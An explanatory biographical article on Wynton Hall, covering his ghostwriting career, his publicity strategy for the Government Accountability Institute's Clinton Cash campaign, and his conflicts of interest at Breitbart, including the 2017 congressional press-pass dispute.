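# Wynton Hall: ghostwriter, Breitbart social media director and author on artificial intelligence

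## Who is Wynton Hall, and how did he become a ghostwriter?

Wynton Hall is an American conservative writer, speechwriter and media strategist. He is the social media director of Breitbart News, the right-wing news and opinion site that Andrew Breitbart founded in 2007, and was previously its managing editor. He has also worked for the Government Accountability Institute (GAI), a conservative research nonprofit in Tallahassee, Florida, that looks for cronyism in politics and business. Hall has collaborated since at least 2007 with Peter Schweizer, the conservative author who leads the institute. For much of his career he was a ghostwriter, paid to write books and speeches that appeared under his clients' names. In March 2026 he published *Code Red*, a book on the politics of artificial intelligence, under his own name.

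### Education and early work

Hall earned a bachelor's degree in political science at the University of Florida and a master's at Texas A&M University, with an emphasis on rhetoric (the study of persuasion) and public affairs. He specialized in how American presidents talk to the public. He interned for Connie Mack, a Republican US senator from Florida, and worked in the Florida State Senate. He taught campaigning, speechwriting and presidential rhetoric at Texas A&M, East Tennessee State University and Bainbridge College in Georgia. These details come from the Hoover Institution, the policy research center at Stanford University where Hall became a visiting fellow.

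A longer biography on Townhall, a conservative opinion site, dates from about 2006, when Hall was 30. By then he had written for the *New York Times*, *USA Today*, National Review Online and academic journals including *Presidential Studies Quarterly* and the *Western Journal of Communication*. In September 2003 he had joined the eight-member National Task Force on the Presidency and Public Opinion. He was also selling speeches and advice to political candidates, US senators, college presidents, lawyers and television personalities, none of whom he named. He did name three companies as clients, including the opinion research firms Harris Interactive and Wirthlin Worldwide.

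Biographies of this kind usually come from their subjects, so the positions and dates in them are more reliable than praise such as "rising star." Still, they show that Hall was working as a scholar of political speech while also writing it for others.

### The article on Reagan's pollster

Hall's best-documented piece of scholarship concerns Richard "Dick" Wirthlin, Ronald Reagan's pollster. Wirthlin founded his own research firm in 1969. According to the Institute for Public Relations (1992), he directed all of Reagan's opinion surveys at the White House and had a key role in planning the president's communications. The *Richard Wirthlin papers*, which fill 248 boxes at the Hoover Institution Library and Archives, include polls for Reagan's campaigns for governor of California and for president, and polls from his years in office.

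In *The invention of ‘quantifiably safe Rhetoric’* (2002), Hall argued that scholars who care how presidents speak to citizens should care equally how presidents "listen" to them. He wrote that presidents since at least Reagan had used polls to choose their words, and he based his case on two of Wirthlin's tools, the Political Information System (PINS) and PulseLine.

PINS was a computer planning system. Wirthlin's staff fed it survey results, past election returns, population figures and judgments about political conditions in each state, and it estimated where Reagan stood with different groups of voters in different places. The staff could then change an assumption, such as having Reagan gain ground with one group, and see how the overall result would change. After the campaign acted, the staff ran the estimates again with new surveys.

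PulseLine measured an audience's reactions to a speech from moment to moment. Researchers gave each member of a test audience a handheld dial to turn one way when they liked what they heard and the other way when they disliked it. A computer averaged the readings and drew them as a line, which analysts matched against a recording of the speech to find the words that made the line jump. They could also draw separate lines for Republicans, Democrats and independents to distinguish phrases that pleased only Reagan's supporters from those with wider appeal. Speechwriters could reuse the phrases that did well and drop the ones that did poorly.

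Hall called the product "quantifiably safe rhetoric", meaning language a president can use with numerical evidence that the audience will approve of it. A high score means that a line carries little political risk for the speaker, but it doesn't measure whether the line is true or the policy behind it is sound.

A Republican National Committee memo from April 1983 describes such a test, though of a television advertisement rather than a line in a speech. Frank Fahrenkopf, the committee's chairman, wrote the memo to Reagan's aides James Baker and Michael Deaver and to Senator Paul Laxalt. The committee had made the advertisement to build support for Reagan's leadership on a bipartisan Social Security law. Wirthlin and his firm, DMI, tested it in Jacksonville, Florida, which Fahrenkopf called "a very tough market." The advertisement raised both Reagan's rating on Social Security and his job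 rating. Reagan had signed the law the day before Fahrenkopf wrote, so the results could help Republicans decide how to present the law but could not affect its contents.

The worry about democracy depends on that difference. Polling gives citizens a say between elections if a president uses it to learn what people want and then acts on it, but not if he uses it only to find the words that will sell a decision he has already made. Hall's wording leans toward the second description. He put "listen" in quotation marks, and his subtitle describes Reagan's use of opinion research as "instrumental." He also repeatedly cited *Politicians Don't Pander* (2000), in which the political scientists Lawrence Jacobs and Robert Shapiro argued that politicians use polls mainly to package policies they already favor. One could reply that speakers have always adjusted their words to their listeners, and that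 a president who explains a policy in terms people respond to may simply be explaining it well. A dial reading cannot distinguish good explanation from salesmanship, because it registers approval in both cases.

In the same year, Hall and John M. King published a paper on a Democratic example of the practice, the "poll-tested, triangulated rhetoric" of Bill Clinton and his adviser Dick Morris. Within two years Hall had gone from studying Wirthlin, his main subject, to writing with him, and by about 2006 he listed Wirthlin's company among his past clients.

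### The books with his name on them

Wiley published *The Greatest Communicator: What Ronald Reagan Taught Me about Politics, Leadership, and Life* in 2004, with Wirthlin and Hall as its authors. The "me" in the subtitle is Wirthlin. In a blurb reproduced by TextbookRush, the former presidential adviser David Gergen wrote that Wirthlin had "waited until now to tell the inside story." Hall was thus helping another man tell his own story, much as a ghostwriter would, but he received credit for it.

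Hall wrote his next book, *Home of the Brave* (Forge, 2006), with Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense. It profiles nineteen highly decorated members of the American armed forces who had fought in Afghanistan and Iraq, and was Weinberger's last major project before his death. In an interview on his publisher's site, Macmillan's *Wynton C. Hall*, Hall explained how the two of them chose from thousands of possible subjects. Security concerns ruled out some people, such as Navy SEALs, who could rarely speak on the record. Hall and Weinberger also wanted a mix of branches and duties, from riflemen and tank crews to hospital corpsmen and military police. They looked for stories that would show civilians the human side of the work, so they asked about music, childhood hobbies and favorite field rations.

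Hall also attacked the press in the same interview. He said the *New York Times* had run fifty front-page articles about the seven soldiers in the Abu Ghraib prison abuse scandal and none about any of the nineteen people in the book. He compared coverage of Iraq to sending camera crews to California for three and a half years to film only its worst crimes. Comparing Abu Ghraib with the stories in the book is lopsided, because the abuse of prisoners by American soldiers was a matter of public accountability in a way that individual bravery is not, and a newspaper would have reason to follow it for months. But his complaint shows that he was already thinking about which stories reach a front page several years before he made that his job at GAI.

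Hall's *The Right Words: Great Republican Speeches That Shaped History* came out from Wiley in 2007. The same year, Texas A&M University Press published *Landmark Speeches of the American Conservative Movement*, which he edited with Schweizer. Schweizer was a research fellow at Hoover from 1999 to 2015, according to American Heritage. As far as the published record shows, the partnership that later took Hall to GAI and Breitbart began with this anthology.

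### The ghostwriting business

Hall set up his own firm, Wynton Hall & Co., in 2008. Ghostwriting is common in publishing, but how ghostwriters are credited varies widely. Fortune (2015) reported that some collaborators get their names on the cover, as Blake Masters did on Peter Thiel's *Zero to One*. Other authors thank a group of helpers, as Hillary Clinton thanked a three-person "book team." Political books and celebrity memoirs often don't credit the writer at all. The interviews, drafting and rewriting can take from a couple of months to several years. Madeleine Morel, who matches ghostwriters with clients, told Fortune the work was "a very intimate process," although stories of nominal authors who never read the finished book are not rare.

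Most of what is public about Hall's firm comes from its own website, as reported by Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group. *Breitbart's Managing Editor Used The Site To Promote His PR Clients*, the group's April 2017 investigation of Hall, described a business made up of Hall and a team of two. They wrote memoirs and speeches, trained clients for media appearances and managed their public image. The image work seemed to be limited to twelve clients, who got strategy calls every two weeks, talking points for interviews, and ghostwritten books and articles.

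Media Matters' companion piece, *Breitbart Is Not Independent, It's The Communications Arm Of The Mercers' Empire*, quotes the firm's list of clients, which includes NBA stars, White House officials, "Hollywood and Bollywood producers and movie stars," Fortune 500 chief executives, Heisman Trophy winners and presidential candidates. The list gives only categories, so nobody outside the firm can check it. The firm's site also carried testimonials from some of the people whose books Hall had worked on, which are firmer evidence because each comes from a named person. In one, Martin Greenfield, a tailor and Holocaust survivor, wrote of Hall, "He became me." Hall's name appears next to Greenfield's on the cover of Greenfield's 2014 memoir, *Measure of a Man*.

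Hall was also senior strategist at Oval Office Writers, a four-man firm that Schweizer and Marc Thiessen founded in 2009. Thiessen had written speeches for President George W. Bush and, before that, all of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's major speeches over three years. Schweizer had been a speechwriting consultant in the Bush White House and had helped Bobby Jindal, then governor of Louisiana, with his autobiography. The firm offered speeches, keynote addresses, congressional testimony and help with fundraising. Its customers included "leading charities", according to Thiessen's author biography on AbeBooks. Like Wynton Hall & Co., the firm published no client list, so it is unclear which jobs Hall did there or how the work was divided between the two businesses.

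### *Time to Get Tough*

Hall's best-known ghostwriting job is Donald Trump's *Time to Get Tough: Making America #1 Again*. Regnery, a conservative publisher, released it in December 2011, when Trump was still talking about running for president in 2012. In the book, Trump proposed abolishing the corporate income tax, putting a 25 percent tax on all imports from China and suing OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Regnery reissued it in 2015 with Trump's campaign slogan, *Make America Great Again!*, as the subtitle.

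Two pieces of evidence suggest that Hall worked on Trump's book, but neither states that he wrote it. Media Matters noted that Trump's acknowledgments thanked Hall and Schweizer among "the team at Regnery Publishing." This puts both men on the project, but the phrase could also cover an editor or a publicist. Trump also supplied a testimonial for the website of Hall's ghostwriting firm, Wynton Hall & Co. Such a firm has an obvious reason to display praise from someone it wrote for, and Trump had no evident reason to praise a stranger.

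Joshua Green, a correspondent for *Bloomberg Businessweek*, came closest to one. He interviewed Hall for the magazine's October 2015 profile of Steve Bannon, the chairman of both Breitbart and GAI. Shortly after the 2016 election, he called Hall "a former Donald Trump ghost writer" on public radio, in On the Media's *Steve Bannon's Jekyll and Hyde Strategies*. Green did not name the book on air, but he had spoken to Hall at length and had no stake in the matter, and his account fits with the acknowledgments and the testimonial. Media Matters was more cautious, though it had a strong motive to tie Breitbart's editors to Trump. It wrote that Schweizer and Hall "appear to have played a role." The evidence makes it very likely that Hall wrote a substantial part of *Time to Get Tough*.

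No public account shows how the work was divided among Hall, the two other contributors and Trump. Schweizer is named in the same line of the acknowledgments as Hall and, having worked on the Jindal autobiography, could as easily have drafted chapters as supplied research. Meredith McIver, a Trump Organization staff writer who had worked on several of Trump's earlier books, also contributed to this one and could have drafted chapters too.

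### How many books has he written?

According to *Wynton Hall*, his biography page on the audiobook service ElevenReader, Hall has "authored or collaborated on twenty-seven books," of which "multiple" were *New York Times* bestsellers. The page names none of them. Public sources support his involvement in seven books, and his involvement in an eighth is uncertain.

| Title | Year | Hall's part |
|---|---|---|
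| *The Greatest Communicator* | 2004 | Co-author with Richard Wirthlin |
| *Home of the Brave* | 2006 | Co-author with Caspar Weinberger |
| *The Right Words* | 2007 | Author |
| *Landmark Speeches of the American Conservative Movement* | 2007 | Co-editor with Peter Schweizer |
| *Time to Get Tough* | 2011 | Ghostwriter for Donald Trump, share unknown |
| *Measure of a Man* | 2014 | Collaborator of Martin Greenfield, on the cover |
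| *Code Red* | 2026 | Author |
| *Presidential Rhetoric: An Annotated Bibliography* | Due in 2007 | Co-editor according to Townhall; publication unconfirmed |

The last entry is uncertain. Townhall described the bibliography as complete and due from Texas A&M University Press in 2007, but a Hoover Institution biography that covers that year's other two books credited Hall with four books and left the bibliography out. That leaves about twenty of the twenty-seven without a title.

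The bestseller claim is harder to test, partly because "bestseller" can mean different things. Hoover called *The Greatest Communicator* a best-selling book, while Townhall specified that it reached Amazon's bestseller list on the day of its release. Amazon recalculates its rankings throughout the day, so a burst of orders can lift a book onto the list for a few hours, whereas the *Times* ranks books on a week of sales. Of the older titles in the table, *Time to Get Tough* has a clear claim to the *Times* list, but "multiple" bestsellers would require at least one more. That book entered the hardcover nonfiction ranking at number 27 on December 25, 2011, and two weeks later was sixth among hardcover business books.

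The figure of twenty-seven is still plausible. A writer who finished two books a year would reach it in under fourteen years, and by 2026 Hall had been in the business for more than twenty. The gap is what one would expect, because ghostwriters usually keep their work confidential. Toni Robino (2016), in *Ghostbusted*, an essay for the agency Gotham Ghostwriters, called confidentiality the first rule of the trade. She was shocked that Tony Schwartz, who had written *The Art of the Deal* with Trump, had just spoken publicly about the experience. Clients pay in part for the impression that they wrote the book themselves, and a ghostwriter who published a full list of his titles would break his word to past clients and put off new ones. Hall can therefore state a flattering total and has a good professional reason never to itemize it. Outsiders can add a title only when a client chooses to name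 him, as Greenfield did on his cover and Trump did, less directly, in his acknowledgments.

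## What did Hall do at the Government Accountability Institute?

Hall was GAI's communications strategist from its first year, 2012, until at least 2016. Schweizer and his researchers investigated politicians' finances, and Hall planned how to publicize their findings. His best-known campaign there was for *Clinton Cash* (2015), Schweizer's book about Bill and Hillary Clinton.

### Founding and funding

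Schweizer and Steve Bannon set up GAI in March 2012, with Schweizer as president and Bannon as chairman. Bannon was a former Goldman Sachs banker who now made political documentaries, including one based on a book Schweizer wrote about Reagan. On March 19 he also became executive chairman of Breitbart News, after Andrew Breitbart's sudden death. He chaired both organizations until 2016, when he left to run Trump's presidential campaign. GAI's *Our Mission* page names Schweizer as the founder and does not mention Bannon.

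A few donors provided nearly all of GAI's funding. The first $2 million came from another conservative charity, according to *How Stephen Bannon's multimedia machine drove a movement and paid him millions*, a *Washington Post* investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. GAI's total revenue in 2012 was $2.2 million, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Government Accountability Institute*. The Mercer Family Foundation then became the main donor, giving $3.7 million of GAI's $6.9 million in revenue from 2013 to 2015, by Media Matters' count. Robert Mercer, a hedge-fund billionaire, funded the foundation, and his daughter Rebekah ran it. She also sat on GAI's board and later chaired it.

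The Mercers paid for GAI's research and owned part of Breitbart, the site that publicized it. GAI also spent more than $200,000 on advertising there.

GAI is a tax-exempt charity, so it may not campaign for or against candidates. Tax specialists told the *Post* that some of Bannon's activities raised questions under that rule. A GAI spokeswoman said the institute had always complied with the law. GAI also pointed to its reports and books on Republicans, including John Boehner, Jeb Bush and Marco Rubio. *Nonprofit Quarterly* (2016) doubted that investigating both parties would settle the legal question.

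### Hall's pay

GAI reported to the tax authorities that Hall worked 40 hours a week. His pay was as follows:

| Year | Pay from GAI |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $101,461 |
| 2013 | $145,231 |
| 2014 | $176,282 |
| 2015 | $175,481 |
| 2016 | $175,000 |
| Total | $773,455 |

The figures for 2012 and 2013 are base pay and come from Nonprofit Quarterly; the others come from ProPublica. The first four years add up to about $598,000, which matches the $600,000 Media Matters reported. In 2014 and 2015, GAI paid Hall more than its vice president, Stuart Christmas, and only Schweizer earned more. That is a lot for a small research group to spend on a publicist, and it suggests the founders cared about media placement as much as research.

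The 40 hours are more doubtful, because from 2013 Hall was also managing editor of Breitbart, where Bannon promised "a 24/7 editorial team," and he was a senior strategist at Oval Office Writers. Nonprofit Quarterly asked whether the charity was getting fair value for what it paid him and the others with second jobs. His jobs may have overlapped, since publicity for GAI's research also gave Breitbart material, but no public record shows how he divided his time.

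Hall's name is missing from the pay data for 2017 onward, but that doesn't prove he left. A charity must name its officers, directors and key employees, and other staff only if they are among its five best paid and earn more than $100,000. The form itself states these rules, for instance in GuideStar's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, GAI's filing for 2021. Hall could have stayed on for less money or none.

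### "Anchor left, pivot right"

Hall explained his method to Joshua Green for *The Vast Right Wing* (2015), Green's *Bloomberg Businessweek* profile of Bannon. Months before a release, he began "storyboarding" the findings, a film term for sketching scenes in order. For Hall, this meant deciding what story to tell with the research and when to release each part.

Next he drew up what he called a "battle map," which listed, by category, every headline he hoped to place and every opinion piece Schweizer would publish. He told Green that some of it was "a wish list" but that "it usually gets done."

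Hall then looked for a mainstream outlet. He said GAI would not go public until it had something so tempting that a serious editor "would be an idiot to pass it up" and let a competitor have it. An exclusive gives a newspaper time to check the material before its rivals see it, and in return GAI could hope for a prominent story under the newspaper's name.

Conservative outlets took over only after that. They could retell the story with heroes and villains and cite the mainstream report as proof. Hall's slogan for the sequence was "Anchor left, pivot right," with "left" meaning papers such as *The New York Times*. Breitbart's readers already disliked Hillary Clinton, so a story there would change few minds. Hall told Green that he didn't want GAI's work to be "trapped in the conservative ecosystem."

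In the passages of the profile that Washington Monthly reprinted, Bannon said newspapers would cooperate because they could no longer afford to let a reporter spend seven months on one story. GAI could, and he called its work "a support function." Reporters can properly take a lead from a partisan source and check it, but checking only establishes whether the facts are right. The source has still chosen which politician to investigate and which facts to hand over.

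The idea behind the slogan was probably Bannon's and the wording Hall's. Hall also turned the idea into a schedule. Green credited the slogan to Hall in the 2015 profile, but a year later he told On the Media that it "comes straight from Bannon's belief" that good research is wasted on right-wing outlets. Bannon thought Republicans had lost the public's attention in the 1990s by chasing wild rumors about the Clintons, such as the theory that they had murdered the White House lawyer Vince Foster. He wanted documented facts that mainstream reporters would take seriously. In 2019 Green called the slogan a phrase Bannon liked to use and said Bannon had "pioneered this model."

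### The *Clinton Cash* campaign

In *Clinton Cash*, Schweizer argued that foreign governments and businesses had sought influence with Hillary Clinton, partly while she was secretary of state, by paying her husband for speeches and giving to the family's foundation. GAI's researchers had searched tax filings, flight logs and foreign government documents for the payments. HarperCollins published the book on May 5, 2015, early in Clinton's presidential campaign.

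The "anchor" came before publication, when Schweizer shared his research with several news organizations, including the *Times* and the *Post*, under exclusive agreements, as Media Matters noted. Jo Becker of the *Times* then wrote a front-page investigation related to Uranium One, a mining company that Russia's state nuclear agency had bought. The article covered a Canadian mining magnate who had given tens of millions of dollars to the Clinton Foundation and had flown Bill Clinton to Kazakhstan on his plane. The *Times* reporting team later stood by the work and said it had investigated the claims independently.

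Breitbart supplied the "pivot." Media Matters counted 15 Breitbart articles mentioning the book on April 20, the day after the *Times* first reported on it. There were 97 in the two weeks before publication, 61 in the month after it, and at least 420 by April 2017. The total overstates outright promotion because it includes any article that refers to the book. The 97 articles are better evidence of a coordinated push because they appeared before most readers could buy a copy. Bannon described the same pattern to Green, saying that "we never really broke a story" but that Breitbart linked to everyone else's.

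The book debuted at number two on the *Times* bestseller list, according to EarlyWord's *Controversy Sells* (2015). Bannon turned it into a documentary, which he said was "for liberals."

It is less clear how much of this was Hall's doing. Green said that Hall storyboarded the anti-Clinton articles he hoped to place. But Hall's battle map for the book has not become public, so outsiders can't compare the articles he wanted with those that appeared, or tell which stories newspapers would have pursued without him.

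### Errors in the book

Shortly after publication, HarperCollins revised the Kindle edition of *Clinton Cash*. Amazon told buyers that the new copy contained "significant revisions." According to CBS News' *"Clinton Cash" publisher corrects errors in book*, the publisher said it had made seven or eight factual corrections and called them "quite minor." Mike Shatzkin, a publishing consultant, said in Marketplace's *Do you know if your e-book's been updated?* (2015) that such corrections were "not common."

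At least two of the changes were substantive, because Schweizer's argument depends on matching payments with official decisions. He had written that TD Bank, a large shareholder in the Keystone XL oil pipeline, paid Bill Clinton for speeches and then announced that it would sell its shares after Hillary Clinton left office. The announcement was a hoax. HarperCollins removed the passage, according to Talking Points Memo's *‘Clinton Cash’ Publisher Makes ‘7-8 Factual Corrections’ To Book*. The publisher also removed a claim that an Irish billionaire had paid Bill Clinton for a set of speeches, according to Business Insider's *The book dogging Hillary Clinton's campaign just made some 'significant' corrections*. If a payment or its supposed result is false, that example fails, though the others can still stand.

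Schweizer made another serious mistake while promoting the book when he said on Fox News on April 26 that Clinton "had veto power" over the Uranium One sale. The State Department was one of nine agencies on the panel that reviewed the sale, and the panel's members could only make recommendations to the president. Schweizer conceded the error on a *Politico* podcast on publication day, according to Media Matters' *Clinton Cash Author Peter Schweizer Admits He's Wrong*. *Time* found no sign that Clinton was personally involved in the decision or even knew about the deliberations.

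The total number of errors is disputed. Media Matters' *Numerous Errors In Clinton Cash Have Been Removed On Kindle* puts it at more than twenty "errors, fabrications, and distortions." That category mixes plain mistakes with contested readings of the evidence, and Media Matters opposes Schweizer. HarperCollins had a commercial reason to keep its own count low. Some of the book's claims held up well. Schweizer wrote that only two of Bill Clinton's thirteen speeches for $500,000 or more fell outside his wife's years as secretary of state, and Carroll (2015), in *Fact-checking ‘Clinton Cash’ author on claim about Bill Clinton’s speaking fees*, rated this "True" for PolitiFact.

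The best defense of the book is that Schweizer did not accuse the Clintons of a crime. He wrote of "serious and alarming questions of judgment" and "possible indebtedness" to foreign interests. In the 2019 Fresh Air interview *How A Political Hit Job Backfired, And Led To Trump's Impeachment Peril*, Green said Schweizer's work was based on facts, arranged in a "suggestive timeline" that leads readers to suspect something dirty. Schweizer made a similar argument that year about Joe Biden's son Hunter, whose post at a Ukrainian gas company he called legal but wrong. This defense fairly answers the claim that he alleged bribery outright, but it justifies his technique less well, because a reader who sees a payment placed next to a decision will usually assume that one caused the other.

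### Did the campaign hurt Clinton?

Green thinks the coverage badly hurt Clinton. Days after the 2016 election, in Fresh Air's *Journalist Says Steve Bannon Had A 'Years-Long Plan' To Take Down Hillary*, he said there was an "elaborate plan to stop Clinton, and it worked." In his account, the coverage led more voters to view her unfavorably, which left her too unpopular to rebuild Barack Obama's winning coalition, and she narrowly lost.

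The early access, the front-page story, the bestseller ranking and the wave of Breitbart articles are all documented. Green also pointed to polls in which Clinton's unfavorable ratings climbed during the spring of 2015, but the idea that the book caused the climb is an inference from timing. He mentioned that coverage of her missing emails and Trump's attacks on her as "crooked Hillary" also hurt her, and no one has separated their effects from the book's. In a close election almost any damage could have been decisive, so his conclusion is possible but can't be confirmed. It also concerns Bannon's whole operation, and Hall's work was only one part of that.

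GAI next tried the same approach with *Secret Empires* (2018), in which Schweizer wrote about Hunter Biden's foreign business, and hoped that mainstream outlets would pick it up. According to Green, the book got a decent amount of attention in conservative media but "never really broke out into the mainstream." He suggested this was because Joe Biden was not yet a candidate, the material mostly concerned his son, and Schweizer had spread his attention over several politicians, including the Republican Mitch McConnell. The book became national news only after Trump took up its claims and pressed Ukraine to investigate the Bidens, which led to his impeachment. So the method seems to need a prominent target at the right moment, which careful planning can't supply. It is unclear whether Hall worked on this launch, which came after his name had disappeared from GAI's pay data.

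### Distinguished Fellow

Hall's current title at GAI is Distinguished Fellow. The institute has given the same title to Jason Chaffetz, a former Republican congressman, who received it in 2021 according to an online copy of the Wikipedia article *Government Accountability Institute*. GAI has published no duties for Hall's post, though it describes a separate program in which its staff help visiting fellows research, edit and fact-check books. GAI's 2024 tax filing, as reproduced in Siviq's *Government Accountability Institute*, does not list Hall among its directors, officers or highly paid staff. The fellowship could therefore be anything from an honorary title to a part-time job paying less than $100,000 a year.

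## What has Hall done at Breitbart News?

Hall began writing for Breitbart in November 2011, became its managing editor in October 2013 and now directs its social media. From 2012 he was also GAI's publicist, and Breitbart regularly covered GAI's research. That overlap was one reason Breitbart's application for permanent press passes to Congress failed in 2017.

### Contributor

Hall first wrote at Breitbart about *Throw Them All Out* (2011), in which Schweizer accused members of Congress of widespread financial corruption. Media Matters found that Hall's first 17 posts, and 22 of his first 24, promoted the book or the debate around it over about six weeks. Some read like press releases announcing a "bombshell revelation." In others, Hall publicized a *60 Minutes* segment on the book, criticized reporters for ignoring it, or reported on politicians who praised it or responded by calling for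 legislation.

Media Matters concluded that Hall had joined Breitbart to promote the book. The series of posts makes that likely, although the article wrongly dates the book to August 2012, months after the posts it describes. GAI did not exist yet, so Hall was then helping a longtime collaborator, not an employer.

The watchdog then reviewed all 1,382 posts that Hall wrote between November 2011 and July 2015, an average of about one a day. It found that 151 of them, or 11 percent, mentioned Schweizer or a GAI product. Of these, 51 mentioned *Throw Them All Out* and 18 were about *Extortion*, Schweizer's 2013 book on how politicians enrich themselves. At least ten more were about GAI's reports on food stamps, President Obama's meetings and his attendance at intelligence briefings.

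Hall usually began his coverage of a GAI report with a burst of posts around its release, giving exclusive details and noting any mainstream coverage. He then wrote up Schweizer's television and radio appearances, and later returned to the findings whenever they were relevant to the news. In doing so, Hall was himself carrying out the "pivot right" half of his slogan in these years.

Media Matters went through every post, so it could not have picked only the damaging ones, and anyone can repeat the count. But a post that mentions Schweizer doesn't necessarily promote him, and Media Matters uses "promoted" and "referenced" for the same 151 posts. It also doesn't report how many of them disclosed Hall's job at GAI, which matters more than the percentage. Nearly nine in ten of Hall's posts were about something else. Schweizer mentioned his own books or GAI in 12 of his 53 Breitbart posts over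 roughly the same period, about twice Hall's rate.

GAI also advertised on Breitbart, paying the site $102,500 in 2013 and $98,000 in 2015, according to tax filings that Media Matters reviewed. GAI had to report the payments because Bannon chaired both organizations. *Extortion* and *Clinton Cash* came out in those years, respectively, so the advertising probably supported the books. No evidence shows that it bought news coverage, and Hall had been writing about Schweizer's work on Breitbart before GAI had money to spend.

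### Managing editor and *Measure of a Man*

In October 2013, Breitbart reorganized its senior staff and made Hall managing editor, second only to the editor-in-chief, Alex Marlow. After the promotion, other writers took over much of the coverage of Schweizer. Hall wrote none of the site's posts about *Clinton Cash*, and it is unclear whether he assigned any.

The clearest conflict of interest from Hall's time as managing editor involves *Measure of a Man*, his collaboration with the tailor Martin Greenfield, which came out on November 10, 2014. In the acknowledgments, Greenfield told Hall that the book "could not have been assembled without your laser vision and talent."

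Over the next three days Breitbart ran at least six stories about the memoir, according to Media Matters, and kept two of them at the top of its front page for a combined 18 hours. Five had no byline. They included two excerpts, summaries of other outlets' coverage, and a recording of the radio host Mark Levin reading from the book, a performance Breitbart called "rhapsodic." The sixth was a written interview with Greenfield under Hall's byline, in which Hall asked him, "Why did you write Measure of a Man?"

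All six stories named Greenfield as the book's only author, and none told readers that Breitbart's managing editor had helped write it. Several linked to its Amazon page. Hall wasn't keeping his role secret, since his name was on the cover. But someone reading the interview would have thought that a journalist was questioning an author, when two co-authors were publicizing their book. Hall wrote that piece himself, so he can hardly have overlooked this. Some collaborators get a share of royalties and others a flat fee, so it is unknown whether he earned more if the book sold well.

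Media Matters found nothing close to this level of coverage at other conservative outlets. Apart from Trump, it documented no other case in which Breitbart promoted one of Hall's private clients while he was managing editor. In July 2015 Bannon praised *Time to Get Tough* on Breitbart as a "smart and serious bestseller" without mentioning that Hall and another of the site's editors had worked on it.

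### The dispute over congressional press passes

In late 2016 Breitbart sought permanent credentials to cover Congress. Reporters without them cannot watch debates from the press galleries, sit in the press section at hearings or move freely around the Capitol to question senators, as The Daily Beast's *Can Breitbart News Go Legit on Capitol Hill?* (2017) explained. Reporters also need the credentials to join the White House Correspondents' Association, whose members take turns traveling with the president.

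The Standing Committee of Correspondents, five journalists elected by their accredited colleagues, decides who gets a pass. Rule 4 in the Senate Press Gallery's *Press Galleries* sets two conditions that are relevant to Hall. Applicants may not do paid "publicity or promotion work" for any organization, and their publications must be editorially independent of any institution that lobbies the federal government or "is not principally a general news organization."

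Hall was not seeking a pass, so the ban on publicity work did not strictly apply to him. The second condition was the problem for Breitbart. GAI is a research institute, not a news organization, so the committee could object to its influence on Breitbart without showing that GAI lobbied anyone.

Breitbart's chief executive, Larry Solov, met the committee in February 2017 and acknowledged that the Mercer family owned part of the site. In March he sent a masthead, or list of senior staff, which named Hall as managing editor and Schweizer as senior editor-at-large. Both also appeared to work for GAI. On March 27 the committee declined to approve the application and asked for a fuller account of what the people on the masthead did, including any roles at GAI (Suebsaeng, 2017, *Breitbart Denied Capitol Hill Permanent Press Credentials*).

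The committee's members said they could accept an owner with political interests. Its secretary, Joseph Morton of the *Omaha World-Herald*, told the hearing that such owners were not unusual. He objected instead to a masthead "full of people with dual roles who are also doing advocacy," in remarks quoted by Media Matters. The chairman, Billy House of Bloomberg News, later told Poynter (2017) that there had to be "a firewall" between an owner's activities and the newsroom.

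According to BuzzFeed News' *Breitbart Has Been Denied Permanent Congressional Press Credentials*, Solov replied in April that GAI and Breitbart were "separate and independent companies, with separate boards and management," and that neither had editorial control over the other. He added that Rebekah Mercer had no editorial control of Breitbart and that Hall had stepped down as managing editor in February.

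The reply did not fully answer the objection, because two companies can be legally separate while the same person plans publicity for one and edits the other. Hall's resignation would have removed one such person, but Schweizer still led GAI and had been on Breitbart's masthead in March. The committee also noticed that Solov's March masthead conflicted with the date he gave for Hall's departure.

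On April 25 the committee voted unanimously to set the application aside without a final ruling. It also refused to extend the temporary passes of Breitbart's reporters beyond May 31. May (2017), in *Breitbart denied media credentials to cover Congress*, quoted the committee's offer to reopen the review if Breitbart took steps to meet Rule 4. Breitbart's spokesman, Chad Wilkinson, said the site was "unequivocally entitled" to credentials and determined to get them. Its reporters could still enter the Capitol, but only through the public entrances, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

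Besides Hall's connection to GAI, the committee was concerned about conflicting dates for Bannon's departure and about Breitbart's Washington office, which was in a townhouse not zoned for business.

The committee's other decisions suggest that it wasn't punishing Breitbart for its politics. It had approved the conservative *Daily Caller* and turned down ThinkProgress, which belonged to a liberal think tank. It had also turned down Media Matters, which publicly urged it to reject Breitbart and published its own investigation of Hall days before the vote. Lee Stranahan, a former Breitbart reporter, raised a broader objection, telling Poynter that the internet had destroyed the old ways of paying for journalism, that outlets on the left also took money from political groups, and that openness about funding was enough. The *Measure of a Man* stories failed that standard too, because Breitbart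 hadn't told its readers about Hall's interest.

Hall does not appear to have publicly answered the charge of conflicts of interest. Solov and Wilkinson spoke for Breitbart, and neither addressed the Greenfield stories.

### When did he stop being managing editor?

The only date Breitbart has given is February 2017, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Solov's masthead still listed Hall in that job as of March 20. On the day of the April vote, CNN's Oliver Darcy reported that a source said Hall was still "very involved" and helping to assign stories, according to Media Matters' *Congressional Credentialing Committee Deals Breitbart A Devastating Rebuke* (2017). Poynter also reported that Hall was still signing in to the newsroom's internal chat on Slack.

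Solov may have sent an outdated list, or Hall may have given up the title and kept much of the work. Breitbart had an obvious reason to want him off the masthead before the committee met again. Hall had probably given up the title by mid-April, when Breitbart told the committee it had no managing editor, but the exact date is unclear.

He did not leave the company. He sits on the board of Young America's Foundation (YAF), a conservative youth organization, and its undated biography of him describes him as a "marketing and social media consultant" to both Breitbart and GAI. Consultants are usually contractors, not employees, so his formal relationship with Breitbart may have changed at some point. The biography credits him with 25 books, two fewer than the ElevenReader page, so it is probably older.

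### Social media director

Hall says he has been Breitbart's social media director for over a decade, which would mean he started by 2016. Media Matters described him as running the site's social media while he was managing editor, so the two jobs overlapped.

Breitbart hasn't published a description of the job. At a news site, a social media director typically decides which stories to post on each platform, when to post them, what wording and picture to use, and whether to link to the site. A link brings visitors, who see the site's advertisements, while a picture or a question keeps people on the platform but may draw more reactions.

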